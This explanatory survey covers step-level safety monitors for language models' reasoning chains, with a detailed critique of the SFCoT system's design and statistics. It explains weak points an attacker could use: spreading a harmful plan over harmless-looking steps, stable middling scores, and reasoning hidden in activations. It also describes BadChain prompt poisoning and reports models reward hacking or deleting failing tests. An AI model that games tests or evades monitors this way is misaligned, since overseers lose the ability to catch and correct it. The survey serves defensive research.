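# Step-level safety monitoring of chain-of-thought reasoning in language models

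## What a step monitor reads and what counts as an error

Step-level safety monitoring means checking a language model's written reasoning for safety, piece by piece, while the model is still producing it. It applies to reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. All the reasoning a model writes before one answer is its chain of thought, or chain (some papers say "trace"). A step is one unit of the chain, such as a sentence or a paragraph. A step monitor is a separate system that judges the safety of each step, either alone or together with the steps before it. Many monitors give a safety score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe).

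Much of the current interest in reading chains for safety goes back to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. It gives two reasons why a chain might be worth reading. First, in a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information from later layers can get back to earlier ones only through the text that the model writes, so a long enough series of dependent inferences has to pass through the chain. Second, models often write out their reasoning even on easier tasks, where they could skip it. The paper describes this kind of monitoring as "imperfect" and says it "allows some misbehavior to go unnoticed", since a model can do part of its reasoning in its internal activations and leave a harmless-looking chain behind. It recommends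 monitoring as an extra layer alongside existing safety methods.

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, found that monitors with access to the chain of thought do better than monitors that see only a model's actions, and that leading models are generally but not perfectly monitorable. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends more research on monitorability. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

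### What the prompt and the answer leave out

Reasoning chains are long and contain false starts, self-corrections and contradictions that a finished answer would not. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,018 chains with harmful or partly harmful content from four open-weight models. The chains averaged 55.9 sentences, and the averages for individual models ranged from 38.6 to 80.0. *ReasoningShield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes some of the difference between chains and final answers to training. It says that developers mostly reward the final answer for being correct and safe, which leaves the chain under much weaker pressure to be safe.

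A prompt filter checks the request before the model starts reasoning, and an answer filter checks only the final answer. In an example from *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), someone asks how to hide mace from airport security, and the model refuses, but only after its chain has gone through ways of hiding it. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) calls an unsafe chain followed by a safe answer a leak, and a harmless-looking chain followed by an unsafe answer an escape. The study ran 15 reasoning models on about 41,000 prompts each and had two language models score every chain and answer for severity, from 1 to 5, on twenty safety principles. Chains scored worse than answers on average for all 15 models, but the largest gap was only 0.0278 points because most outputs were harmless at both stages. An answer filter misses a small number of bad cases.

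How much a leak matters depends on who can see the chain. If users read it, or the operator logs it or passes it to other software, the refusal at the end comes too late. If nobody ever sees it, it is harder to say what harm the leak does. In an escape, the monitor may find nothing wrong in the chain, so an operator who installs a step monitor still needs the answer filter.

Monitors also differ in when they can act. A filter on the whole response must wait until the model has finished, while a check on every token (a word or part of a word) has to judge fragments. *SentGuard* (2026) argues that judgements on fragments are unstable and often raise false alarms, and presents checking each sentence as a workable middle option.

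Even a full sentence can be ambiguous when it first appears. In an example from Kakkar and colleagues, a sentence noting that an activity is illegal counts as genuine caution if a refusal follows, but as a cosmetic disclaimer if harmful help follows. The language model that labelled most of their data was given the whole chain. A live monitor has only the steps so far, which isn't enough to classify some steps.

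### A short chain from prompt to verdict

Suppose someone has lost the key to their garden shed and asks how to get in without wrecking the door. This is an invented case, and so are the scores. The reasoning model writes four steps, and the step monitor scores each one as it appears:

1. The user owns the shed and wants to get in without damage. (0.97)
2. On many sheds the hinge screws are on the outside, so a screwdriver will take the door off. (0.58)
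3. That would work on a neighbour's shed too, but the user says this one is theirs. (0.76)
4. Suggest the hinges first, and a locksmith if the screws are out of reach. (0.95)

The operator has set the monitor to stop the chain at any score below 0.40 and to let through anything above 0.70. Steps 1, 3 and 4 pass. Step 2 scores in between, which is understandable because it describes how to get past a locked door. The monitor therefore rewords step 2 in three ways and scores the new versions at 0.72, 0.75 and 0.71. These scores are close together and all above 0.70, so the step passes and the user gets the advice about hinges.

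The range from 0.40 to 0.70 is the uncertain band, which *SFCoT* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls the gray zone. A second check is any further test that a system applies only to cases inside the band. The rewording test above is one kind, called a consistency check, which tests whether the verdict stays the same when the wording changes. Another option is to send the doubtful step to a larger and slower model. A series of classifiers in which a fast one settles the easy cases and passes on the rest is called a cascade. These methods concentrate effort where the score is least informative. Whether this works depends on how often the first score is wrong outside the band, because the system doesn't check those cases again.

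Two related designs look similar but work differently. *PGuard* (2026) runs a fast scorer on all traffic and sends only the content it flags to a slower guard. The guard can clear false alarms, but it can't catch harmful content that the scorer let through. Li, Wang and colleagues use a middle label, "potentially harmful", worth 0.5 on a scale where 1 means harmful (the reverse of the scale above). It covers chains that hint at a harmful method without the details needed to carry it out. A monitor can assign this label to the content with full confidence, whereas the score of 0.58 in the shed example indicates doubt about the verdict.

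### Harmful content, bad reasoning and bad intent

The shed monitor checked for harmful content, meaning instructions, details or encouragement that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. A step can also have two other kinds of problem, and a monitor for one of the three may be nearly useless for detecting the others.

One kind of error is faulty reasoning, whether the model makes the mistake unaided or an attacker induces it. In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) require that a chain stick to the task, that each step follow from the question and the earlier steps, and that the whole chain make progress towards an answer. In their running example, a school problem, the model must work out how many clips Natalia sold altogether if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. The answer is 72. A chain that misreads "half as many" as "twice as many" gets 144. Another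 adds 48 and 24 to make 62, which is an arithmetic error, and a third checks the division over and over and never finishes. Any content filter would rightly pass all three chains.

Their monitor is an ordinary language model with a long prompt. It receives the question and every step so far, and it halts the reasoning model at the first faulty step. On 600 chains, it found the right step 92% of the time. The best alternative, a process reward model, is trained to score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, and it was right 74.33% of the time. A classifier built to catch malicious instructions in prompts was right 4.67% of the time. The monitor also worked against live attacks, including BadChain, which plants corrupted worked examples in the prompt so that the model copies their reasoning towards a wrong answer. BadChain succeeded on 89% of questions against the model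 DeepSeek-V3.2 without a monitor, and on 0.5% with this one.

The remaining target is intent to misbehave, the main concern of the 2025 position paper. Korbak and colleagues point out that models that exploit a flaw in their training rewards or sabotage a task often write this in the chain, sometimes as bluntly as "Let's hack". Such a step may contain nothing dangerous to a reader, and its logic may be sound. For example, if a coding agent plans to delete a failing test instead of fixing the program, a content filter would detect only a remark about software, and a logic checker might accept the plan as a valid way to make the failure go away. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for detecting this intent, with four automated layers backed by human responders. The bottom layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal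 activations instead of its text.

Most step-level studies that use an uncertain band concern harmful content. Wang and colleagues' monitor attaches a confidence figure to each verdict, but it uses only the yes-or-no verdict to decide whether to stop the chain. Results about bands and second checks on harmful content may not apply to the other two targets, whose doubtful cases differ in kind.

### Counting mistakes

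Stopping the shed chain at step 2 would have been a false positive. If the shed had belonged to a neighbour, passing a plan to burgle it would have been a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of safe items that the monitor flags, and the false negative rate is the share of unsafe items that it lets through. Attack success rate measures the reasoning model and monitor together. It is the share of adversarial prompts, written by an attacker to draw out an unsafe answer, that result in one.

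These figures are hard to interpret without knowing what the items are. For example, a hypothetical test has 50 ordinary prompts and 50 adversarial ones, each with one ten-step chain. Every step in the ordinary chains is safe, while each adversarial chain has three unsafe steps and seven safe ones. The monitor flags a chain if it flags any step in it, and a flagged chain produces no answer.

| Unit | Safe | False alarms | Unsafe | Misses |
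|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 850 | 17 | 150 | 60 |
| Chain | 50 | 9 | 50 | 4 |
| Adversarial prompt | – | – | 50 | 3 unsafe answers |

Counted per step, the monitor's false positive rate is 2% (17 out of 850) and its false negative rate is 40% (60 out of 150). The same monitor's rates are 18% and 8% when counted per chain, because it has ten chances to raise a false alarm in an ordinary chain and three chances to raise a correct one in an adversarial chain. The attack success rate is lower still, at 6% (3 out of 50), because one of the four adversarial chains the monitor missed ended in a refusal.

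So the same monitor could be correctly reported as missing 40% of dangers in one paper and 8% in another. The 8% figure looks better, but under that measure a chain counts as caught even if the monitor missed two unsafe steps and flagged only the third, which is a partial failure for a user who watches the chain as it appears.

The ratio of false alarms to real ones also depends on the mix of prompts. Half of the prompts in the example are adversarial, a share no real service would see. If one prompt in a thousand were adversarial, an 18% false positive rate on chains would produce about 180 false alarms for every real one.

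Published figures also need careful reading, because they depend on the dataset and on what each paper counts. Wang and colleagues count false positives per chain. Their monitor interrupted 2.07% of correct chains in one dataset and 5.75% in another, while the rate for the process reward model they compared it with rose from 3.63% to 41.09%. A single rate can therefore reflect the test set as much as the monitor. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful when the model gives a wrong answer to a maths problem. Pan and colleagues count one as successful when the model gives an unsafe response to a jailbreak prompt, which is designed to get around a model's safety training. The two sets of attack results shouldn't be ranked together because they measure different failures.

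Guard performance also depends on the kind of text. Wu and colleagues tested 18 guard models (language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe) on prompts, chains and final answers. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a guard's flags that are right with the share of unsafe items it catches. The average was 75.75% on prompts, 70.53% on answers and 66.31% on chains. One guard, WildGuard, fell from 86.37% on prompts to 59.63% on chains. The guard with the best F1 score on chains still missed 13.65% of the unsafe ones and flagged 15.77% of the safe ones. The reference labels came mostly from a majority vote of three language models, so some of those apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. But a year earlier, Li, Wang and colleagues had also found lower performance on chains than on answers, using labels from three human experts. On output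 from the model Grok-3, the guard LlamaGuard-4 scored 44.7% on answers and 29.3% on chains. In both studies the guards judged each chain as a whole, so neither gives an error rate for single steps.

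## A complete system with an uncertain band: SFCoT

SFCoT (Safer Chain-of-Thought), which Pan and colleagues published in March 2026, is a step monitor for harmful content with an uncertain band and a second check. Few published systems combine all of these parts at the level of single steps. The paper also tests the system without the second check, but it is short and omits several settings needed to rebuild the system.

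### From a chain to a score

The first component is a parser, which separates the chain from the final answer and cuts the chain into steps. Qwen3-8B, the model in the experiments, writes its reasoning between a pair of special tags, so the parser can easily extract the chain. It then splits the chain using regular expressions, which are rules for matching patterns in text. The paper doesn't include the rules, so it is unclear whether a typical step is a sentence or a paragraph. For closed models such as GPT-4, Pan and colleagues suggest prompting or fine-tuning the model to produce separate steps.

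It is also unclear whether the monitoring runs while the model is still generating. The paper describes real-time checks that can halt the model, but its parser extracts the chain together with the final answer, which exists only once the model has finished. A system that waits for the answer can still correct the chain and have the model answer again, but a user who watched the chain appear would already have seen any unsafe steps.

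SFCoT gives each step three safety scores. The lexical score is based on a list of sensitive words and a set of regular expressions, and is meant to catch simple, explicit violations. The semantic score comes from a small neural network that processes the step's meaning, so it can detect evasive phrasing that contains no listed word. The policy score is based on the step's context in the wider chain, including attempts to get around the rules and contradictions between steps. The paper doesn't identify the neural network or explain how to compute the policy score.

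The step's overall score, S, is a weighted sum:

S = 0.3 × lexical + 0.5 × semantic + 0.2 × policy

The doubtful step in the shed example points out that the hinge screws are on the outside. Suppose its lexical score is 0.60, because "take the door off" resembles a pattern on the list. Its semantic score is 0.50, and its policy score is 0.75, because an earlier step established that the user owns the shed. The weighted sum is 0.18 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.58, the step's score in the example.

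Because SFCoT adds the scores, no single score can lower a step's total very much. If the semantic network gives a step the worst possible score, 0, and the other two scores are both 1, the total is still 0.5.

| Score at 0, with the other two at 1 | Total |
|---|---|
| Lexical | 0.7 |
| Semantic | 0.5 |
| Policy | 0.8 |

With the shed monitor's thresholds of 0.40 and 0.70, the most dangerous possible rating from the semantic network would only send a step to the second check, and a policy score of 0 would not on its own stop a step from passing. This is awkward because only the policy score depends on the rest of the chain. Spreading a dangerous plan over several harmless-looking steps is an obvious way to get past a step monitor, and the policy score, which might catch this in SFCoT, can lower the total by at most 0.2. The upper threshold would have to be 0.8 or higher for a policy score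 of 0 to have any effect on its own.

The formula also needs all three scores for every step, so the word list, which the paper presents as a rapid screen, saves no time unless the system has a shortcut that the paper doesn't mention.

### Pass, stop or check again

SFCoT sorts steps by their total scores. If a step is highly safe, the model continues. If its score is below a threshold, τ, the system treats the step as explicitly unsafe, cuts off the chain and halts the model. Steps in between are in the gray zone and go to the paraphrase check. This scheme needs two thresholds, but the paper gives a symbol only for the lower one and doesn't give a value for either.

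Pan and colleagues also state the overall goal that the safety score of a whole interaction should be at least τ with probability 1 − ε, where ε is the risk the operator will tolerate. They don't say how step scores combine into a score for the interaction, and they never estimate the probability, so the formula is best read as a statement of intent.

For the paraphrase check, the system writes several paraphrases of the step by swapping in synonyms, rewording it or changing the style. It scores each one with the same weighted sum and calculates the variance of the scores. If the variance is above a limit, δ, the system rewrites the step. High variance suggests that the original wording may have been chosen to evade the scorer.

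Here are two invented steps with four paraphrase scores each:

| | Paraphrase scores | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 0.58, 0.61, 0.59, 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.00025 |
| Scattered | 0.90, 0.30, 0.80, 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.065 |

If the limit were 0.01, the system would rewrite the scattered step but not the tight one, even though both have the same mean.

The paper doesn't specify what happens next to the tight step, which is in the middle of the uncertain band but hasn't triggered a rewrite. Perhaps it passes. If so, a step that scored a steady 0.41 would pass too, even though that score is just above the point where the shed monitor would have stopped the chain.

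In a worse case, a step scores 0.50 and its four paraphrases score 0.20, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.20. Every paraphrase is clearly unsafe, but the variance is only 0.0002, so the variance rule does not trigger an intervention. Low variance means that the score is stable, and a dangerous step can have a stable score as easily as a safe one. An obvious fix is to compare the new scores with the thresholds as well, as the shed monitor did. Pan and colleagues may have intended this, since they print a formula for the mean, but their text ties the intervention only to the variance.

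The rule could also misfire on harmless steps, because 30% of the score depends on a word list and rewording can change whether a step matches it. A programming step about how to "kill" a frozen process might match the list, while versions with "end" or "stop" would not. If only the lexical score changes, from 0 to 1, the total rises by 0.3. Two versions scoring 0.5 and two scoring 0.8 have a variance of 0.0225, more than twice the limit in the example.

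A rewrite is meant to steer the rest of the chain in a safe direction. If several attempts fail, the system gives a warning or some other response instead. The paper doesn't specify the number of paraphrases, the variance limit, the number of attempts, or which model writes the paraphrases and rewrites. Other researchers could build something like SFCoT from this description, but couldn't reproduce the version used in the experiments.

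### The test on 195 jailbreak prompts

The main experiment measured the attack success rate of jailbreak prompts against Qwen3-8B. Pan and colleagues compared the full system with the unprotected model, an answer filter, and two reduced versions of SFCoT. The percentages below are theirs, but all counts, tests and corrected percentages in the rest of this section are recalculations from them.

| Version | Attack success rate | Unsafe responses out of 195 |
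|---|---|---|
| No protection | 58.97% | 115 |
| Answer filter only | 45.13% | 88 |
| SFCoT without the paraphrase check | 18.46% | 36 |
| SFCoT without rewriting | 13.85% | 27 |
| Full SFCoT | 12.31% | 24 |

The paper mentions a pool of 20,000 attack samples and a subset of 195 for "rapid validation and debugging". All five percentages match whole numbers out of 195, so the results almost certainly come from the subset. If the researchers also adjusted their thresholds on these prompts while debugging, the system would probably do worse on new ones.

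The pool comes from JailBreakV-28K, which Luo, Liu and colleagues built in *JailBreakV* (2024) to test models that accept images as well as text. They started with 2,000 harmful requests covering 16 safety policies and turned them into jailbreak prompts using several known methods, including ready-made templates, automatically generated strings, persuasion techniques and veiled wording. They tried the prompts on eight language models and kept the 5,000 that worked on the most models. Pairing each of these with four kinds of image gave 20,000 items, but a text-only model such as Qwen3-8B can use only the 5,000 texts.

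The prompts were strong against models from 2024 and earlier, but the people who wrote them knew nothing about SFCoT. The experiment doesn't include an attacker who adapts to the monitor, for example by looking for requests that produce steps with consistently middling scores.

Even so, the unprotected model gave 115 unsafe responses to the 195 prompts, while the full system gave 24. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, but its cause is harder to determine.

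Pan and colleagues take the comparison with the answer filter as evidence that safety checks need to work on the chain, but the filter, which they don't name, was weak. It stopped 27 of 115 unsafe responses, or 23%. A classifier that catches so few can't get an F1 score above 38%, even with no false alarms. The guard models that Wu and colleagues tested averaged 70.53% on answers, though on different data, so the comparison is rough. SFCoT also differs from the filter in its classifiers and in what it does after a bad score. A fairer test would have used SFCoT's own scorer on the final answers. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from reading steps and how much from a better scorer.

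*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that a comparison of attack success rates is meaningful if the rates estimate comparable things and are valid measurements of those things. Whether they are depends heavily on the judge, meaning the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. The SFCoT paper doesn't name one. If the judge was a classifier similar to SFCoT's own scorer, the system would have been removing just the kind of text that the judge looked for, and the results would make it look more effective than it is.

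The five rates in the table come from the same model, apparently the same prompts, and presumably the same judge, so they are easier to compare with one another than with rates from other papers.

### How much the paraphrase check adds

Most of the drop in attack success came from scoring the steps and acting on the clearly unsafe ones, which reduced the number of unsafe responses from 115 to 36. Adding the paraphrase check reduced it to 24, accounting for 12 of the 91 unsafe responses that the full system prevented, or about 13%.

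The paper reports this last drop as a relative decrease of 49.9%, but the correct figure is 33% (12 divided by the starting value of 36). For the paraphrase check, Pan and colleagues divided by the final value instead of the starting value. They made the same mistake for rewriting, where the printed 12.5% should be 11.1%. They calculated the decrease correctly when comparing SFCoT with the unprotected model (91 divided by 115 is 79.1%).

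A third fewer successful attacks would still be a useful gain, but with 195 prompts a gap of 12 could partly be luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a simple way to compare two systems when only their overall rates are available. It treats the two sets of results as independent and calculates the standard error of the gap as the square root of the sum of the two rates' squared standard errors. Here the gap is 6.2 percentage points and its standard error is 3.6, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 13 points. The p-value is about 0.09, meaning that if the check had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 9% of the time.

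That calculation discards information if both versions faced the same prompts, as they seem to have done. Some prompts are harder to defend against than others, whatever the version, and Miller recommends comparing systems item by item to cancel out this variation. For yes-or-no results, the standard paired method is McNemar's test, according to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020). The test uses only the items on which the two systems disagree.

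The SFCoT paper doesn't publish those numbers, but its totals limit what they can be. Let *b* be the number of prompts that went from unsafe to safe with the paraphrase check, and *c* the number that went from safe to unsafe. Then *b* − *c* must be 12, and the test statistic is:

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 144 / (12 + 2*c*)

If *c* is 0, the p-value is below 0.001 and there is little doubt that the check works. The p-value is below the usual cut-off of 0.05 only if *c* is 12 or less.

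An extra safety check can appear to make some responses unsafe because language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes sampling at a temperature of 0.6 for all tests in thinking mode, which allows this variation. *c* should be close to 0 if Pan and colleagues applied both versions to the same saved chains, but it could be much higher if they ran the model afresh each time. The check probably helps, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it. Even without pairing, about 540 prompts per version would have given an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size, and the source had 5,000.

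The paper reports that 23.08% of all evaluated steps went through the check, which affects how much computation the check adds. This percentage also matches 45 of the 195 prompts. The match could be a coincidence, but only about 2% of two-decimal percentages would correspond to a whole number of prompts. It seems more likely that 45 prompts had at least one uncertain step.

The two readings imply very different amounts of checking. If 23% of steps were uncertain, a chain of 20 steps would need four or five checks on average, each with its own set of paraphrases to write and score, whereas if 23% of prompts were affected, more than three-quarters of the chains would need no check. The paper calls SFCoT efficient but reports no running times that would help to decide between the readings. Because all of these prompts were attacks, the 23% figure doesn't show what share of ordinary requests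 would end up in the band under either reading.

### What rewriting and false alarms cost

The system could cut the chain off at a doubtful step instead of rewriting that step. In the version without rewriting, 27 attacks succeeded, compared with 24 for the full system. This difference could easily be due to chance (unpaired p ≈ 0.65), so there is no good evidence that rewriting makes the model safer, though it doesn't seem to make it less safe either.

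The case for rewriting gray-zone steps rests on the quality of the output. Pan and colleagues had a language model rate responses from 1 to 5 for usefulness and naturalness. SFCoT's responses scored 4.6, while responses from chains cut off at gray-zone steps scored 2.1. It makes sense that broken-off responses would score badly on such a scale. But Pan and colleagues don't say which prompts the responses came from. If they were the jailbreak prompts, it is unclear what would count as a useful response, and the scores are weak evidence of how useful the responses would be to people with ordinary questions.

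The paper also reports that rewriting produced safe text 89.23% of the time. This percentage also corresponds to a whole number out of 195 (174), which is puzzling because only prompts with uncertain steps should have needed rewrites. Either the researchers tested rewriting separately on every prompt, or the figure counts something else.

The ordinary tasks came from three standard benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, GSM8K has school maths problems, and MBPP has short programming exercises.

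| Benchmark | Baseline | With SFCoT | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 76.89% | 69.84% | 7.05 |
| GSM8K | 89.84% | 82.67% | 7.17 |
| MBPP | 69.80% | 63.28% | 6.52 |

Pan and colleagues report that SFCoT preserves 91.2% of the model's performance on average, which they consider a relatively small loss. The loss looks larger when measured by wrong answers, whose share on GSM8K rose from 10.16% to 17.33%, an increase of about 70%.

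They suggest that some benchmark questions contain safety risks, which SFCoT then rewrites or filters. That could be true of a few questions in MMLU, which covers subjects such as medicine and security. It is hard to believe of the school problems in GSM8K, such as the one about Natalia's clips, yet GSM8K lost the most points. A more plausible explanation is that SFCoT raised false alarms and rewrote or cut off steps that had nothing wrong with them.

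The paper gives no false positive rate for harmless steps or chains, so the benchmarks are the nearest substitute. If unnecessary interventions caused the whole loss on GSM8K, SFCoT must have interfered with at least 7% of those chains. The real share would be higher, because rewriting a step often leaves the final answer unchanged. Other parts of the set-up, such as a different prompt format or a limit on chain length, could also have lowered the scores.

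Another problem is that all three baseline figures match, to two decimal places, the ones *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives for Qwen3-8B-Base. This is the model before the later training that taught it to reason between tags, and SFCoT's parser relies on those tags. The most likely explanation is that Pan and colleagues copied the baseline from the report and ran SFCoT on the finished model.

If so, they compared SFCoT with a weaker model than the one it was protecting. The Qwen Team doesn't report the finished model's score on MMLU, but does report one on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the test. There the base model scored 76.17%, and the finished model scored 87.5% when it reasoned before answering. If the improvement on MMLU was similar, SFCoT actually lowered the score by about 18 points instead of 7.

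## Dividing reasoning into steps and labelling them

Pan and colleagues describe every step that SFCoT's parser produces as independently interpretable, which is a strong assumption. Whether it holds depends on where the parser cuts the chain. *TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping chains early to save computation (unrelated to the TRACE benchmark), lists four main approaches to dividing a chain and finds no agreed definition of a step.

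### Where to cut

Splitting the reasoning at every sentence lets a monitor act early and locate a problem precisely. But a sentence's meaning can depend on its neighbours. Suppose the second step of the shed chain had been two sentences: "On many sheds the hinge screws are on the outside. Undo them and the door comes off." The first only describes sheds, and the second doesn't specify what to undo. A scorer might pass both, although together they describe a way past a locked door.

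Splitting reasoning into sentences is also difficult. *RAPO* (2026) splits at full stops, which would cut a decimal number in half. In HarmThoughts, some list numbers appear at the end of the previous item. One of its "sentences", from a chain about fake identity documents, is several hundred words long and has a single label, although it covers both how officials spot forgeries and how to avoid getting caught.

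Most papers split at blank lines instead, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026). *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defends the convention by citing PRM800K, a dataset of maths solutions with human labels on line-separated steps, but acknowledges that few studies have tested it directly. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*. They sorted the paragraphs of maths chains into 17 kinds of reasoning and found that 82.2% fitted exactly one kind. Splitting 100 of the chains into sentences produced about 1.63 times as many units and broadly the same findings. A monitor that scores every unit would therefore need about 63% more calls to the scorer. Because the study covered only maths chains, it doesn't show how often a paragraph mixes harmless sentences with a dangerous one.

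When a paragraph mixes harmless sentences with a dangerous one, the harmless ones can dilute the score, and anyone watching the chain sees the dangerous sentence before the monitor has scored it. *StepWiser* (2025) points out that blank lines also often separate an explanation from its equation. *Reasoning Jury* reduces this problem by cutting only at blank lines that follow a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, so a line ending in a colon stays with what follows.

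If a model writes no blank lines, the whole chain becomes one step and the monitor has nothing to score until the end. A token limit prevents this. Wang and colleagues, for example, end a step at a blank line or at 512 tokens. The limit can split a sentence and separate a plan from its purpose, but this does less damage in their system because the monitor also receives all earlier steps. *Self-ReSET* (2026) treats each token as a step, but its guard evaluates all the text up to that token, so no boundary can separate a sentence from what came before it.

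A language model can also find the boundaries. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, asked GPT-4o to cut chains into the smallest units with a single purpose, and told it not to split at every sentence. They compared its boundaries with those of three experts on 200 chains, and its F1 score was 0.912. The open-weight Qwen-2.5-72B scored 0.885, while two older methods based on the small language model BERT scored 0.412 and 0.456. However, *Reasoning Jury* warns that a model may place the boundaries differently on each run and may alter the text when copying it. GPT-4o also worked on complete chains, which a live monitor doesn't have.

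Hand-written rules can place step boundaries close to where a language model would, at much lower cost. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses rules that detect transition words typical of each reasoning model. On 545 chains of thought for science questions, 91.5% of the units matched a segmentation by GPT-5 Mini, 8.4% were too long and fewer than 0.1% were too short. Units that are too long bring back the problems of dilution and delay for a safety monitor.

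### Judging a step in context

Better step boundaries can't settle every label, because some labels depend on what comes next. The legal warning from HarmThoughts is a complete sentence with a clear meaning, but it is labelled Risk Acknowledgement (safety-preserving) if a refusal follows and Performative Safety (harmful) if harmful help follows.

*RAPO* can't make this distinction. It counts a sentence as safe reasoning if it contains any string from a list that includes "illegal", "harm" and "hate", so both versions of the warning count as safe. Any sentence containing "pharmacy" or "whatever" also counts, because those words contain "harm" and "hate". The paper uses this method to estimate how much safe reasoning a chain contains, and a rough count may be enough for that, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to stop a chain.

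How much the preceding text helps seems to vary with the task. In *Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting* (2026), a study of German climate news, a classifier lost about ten F1 points when it no longer received the sentence before the one it was judging. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026), which used web searches to check the steps of jailbreak answers, adding the preceding context to each step improved none of the measures on three datasets. Safety labels that depend on a sentence's role are probably closer to the news task, since a factual claim can often be checked without knowing why someone made it. Neither study tested safety labels on reasoning chains.

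A live monitor can't see the text that comes after the step it is judging. *StepSafe* (2026), which labels the steps of AI agents, takes this into account. The model that proposes each label sees only what was visible at that point, and an automatic check rejects any label that refers to future events. HarmThoughts instead labels a sentence by what it turned out to be doing, so a monitor could make the best possible judgement of the legal warning from the text available so far and still count as wrong.

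Waiting for more text makes the judgement easier, but the judgement may then come too late to be useful. In *StepSafe*'s tests, the guard model Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B flagged 43.7% of unsafe agent runs, but only 24.4% in time, so more than two-fifths of its detections were late.

A sentence can be labelled without reading the text after it if the label describes what the sentence states rather than its purpose. *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought* (Chacón Menke, Tan and Kamioka, 2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to label 52,473 sentences with up to three of 20 behaviours each. One behaviour is stating a legal concern, which fits a legal warning whatever comes next. Another is noting a risk while giving harmful details, but this label can't capture a disclaimer that comes several sentences before the harm. Most responses in the dataset were fairly harmless, so it contains less of the harmful material that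 a monitor most needs to recognise.

### HarmThoughts and its sixteen labels

Kakkar and colleagues took the 1,018 chains in HarmThoughts from the training data of ReasoningShield, where 785 were labelled "harmful" and 233 "partly harmful". The chains contain 56,931 sentences, each with exactly one of 16 labels based on its role in the chain. The labels fall into three groups, and the harmful group has four types.

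| Group | Labels | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful: disabling safety | Refusal Suppression, Constraint Reframing, Performative Safety | 2.9% |
| Harmful: enabling compliance | Intent Rationalization, Persona Adoption | 2.1% |
| Harmful: executing harm | Task Decomposition, Domain Knowledge Elicitation, Harmful Verification, Challenge Engineering | 60.5% |
| Harmful: concealing harm | Obfuscation | 3.5% |
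| Safety-preserving | Risk Acknowledgement, Safe Alternative, Compliance Check | 8.5% |
| Neutral | Intent Assessment, Filler Sentences, Ethical Deliberation | 22.6% |

Several pairs of labels are easy to confuse. For example, Intent Assessment covers neutral steps in which the model considers what the user might want, while Intent Rationalization covers harmful steps in which it settles on an innocent motive to justify helping. The only difference can be whether the model has reached a conclusion about the user's motive.

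Eight people, selected from 12 candidates with a screening test, labelled 691 sentences from 13 chains. They worked in two groups of four on separate chains. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other. Fleiss' kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of annotator pairs that gave a sentence the same label, averaged over all sentences. Four annotators form six pairs, so if three choose one label and the fourth chooses another, three of the six pairs agree and that sentence contributes 0.5. Pₑ is the agreement expected if annotators picked labels at random with the same overall frequencies. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

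The label frequencies in the full dataset imply a Pₑ of about 0.21. If the human sample had similar frequencies, two annotators gave the same label to about 79% of sentences in one group and 84% in the other. That is good agreement for 16 labels, but the trained annotators still disagreed on roughly one sentence in five or six. Some of those disagreements would have been between two harmful labels, and these matter little for a monitor that only decides whether to stop.

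The annotators and researchers then discussed the disagreements, refined the definitions and settled the final labels by majority vote. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full dataset for $22.38, using the definitions and the human-labelled chains as examples. Kakkar and colleagues report that the overall mix of labels closely matched the human one. This is reassuring but weak evidence of agreement, because two annotators can use each label equally often and still apply it to different sentences.

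They then tested how well detectors could reproduce the labels. The main measure was macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the labels with equal weight, so Refusal Suppression, with 296 sentences, counts as much as Domain Knowledge Elicitation, with 22,310. Detectors that use a model's internal activations scored roughly 0.70 to 0.85 when they only had to separate harmful from safe sentences, and about 0.25 to 0.50 with all 16 labels.

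Prompted language models scored between 0.33 and 0.56 on the 16 labels. When given worked examples, Gemini 2.0 Flash returned no usable label for 34% of sentences. Kakkar and colleagues say that such failures were often refusals to process harmful text. An operator using a general-purpose model as a monitor would need a rule for handling sentences without a usable label.

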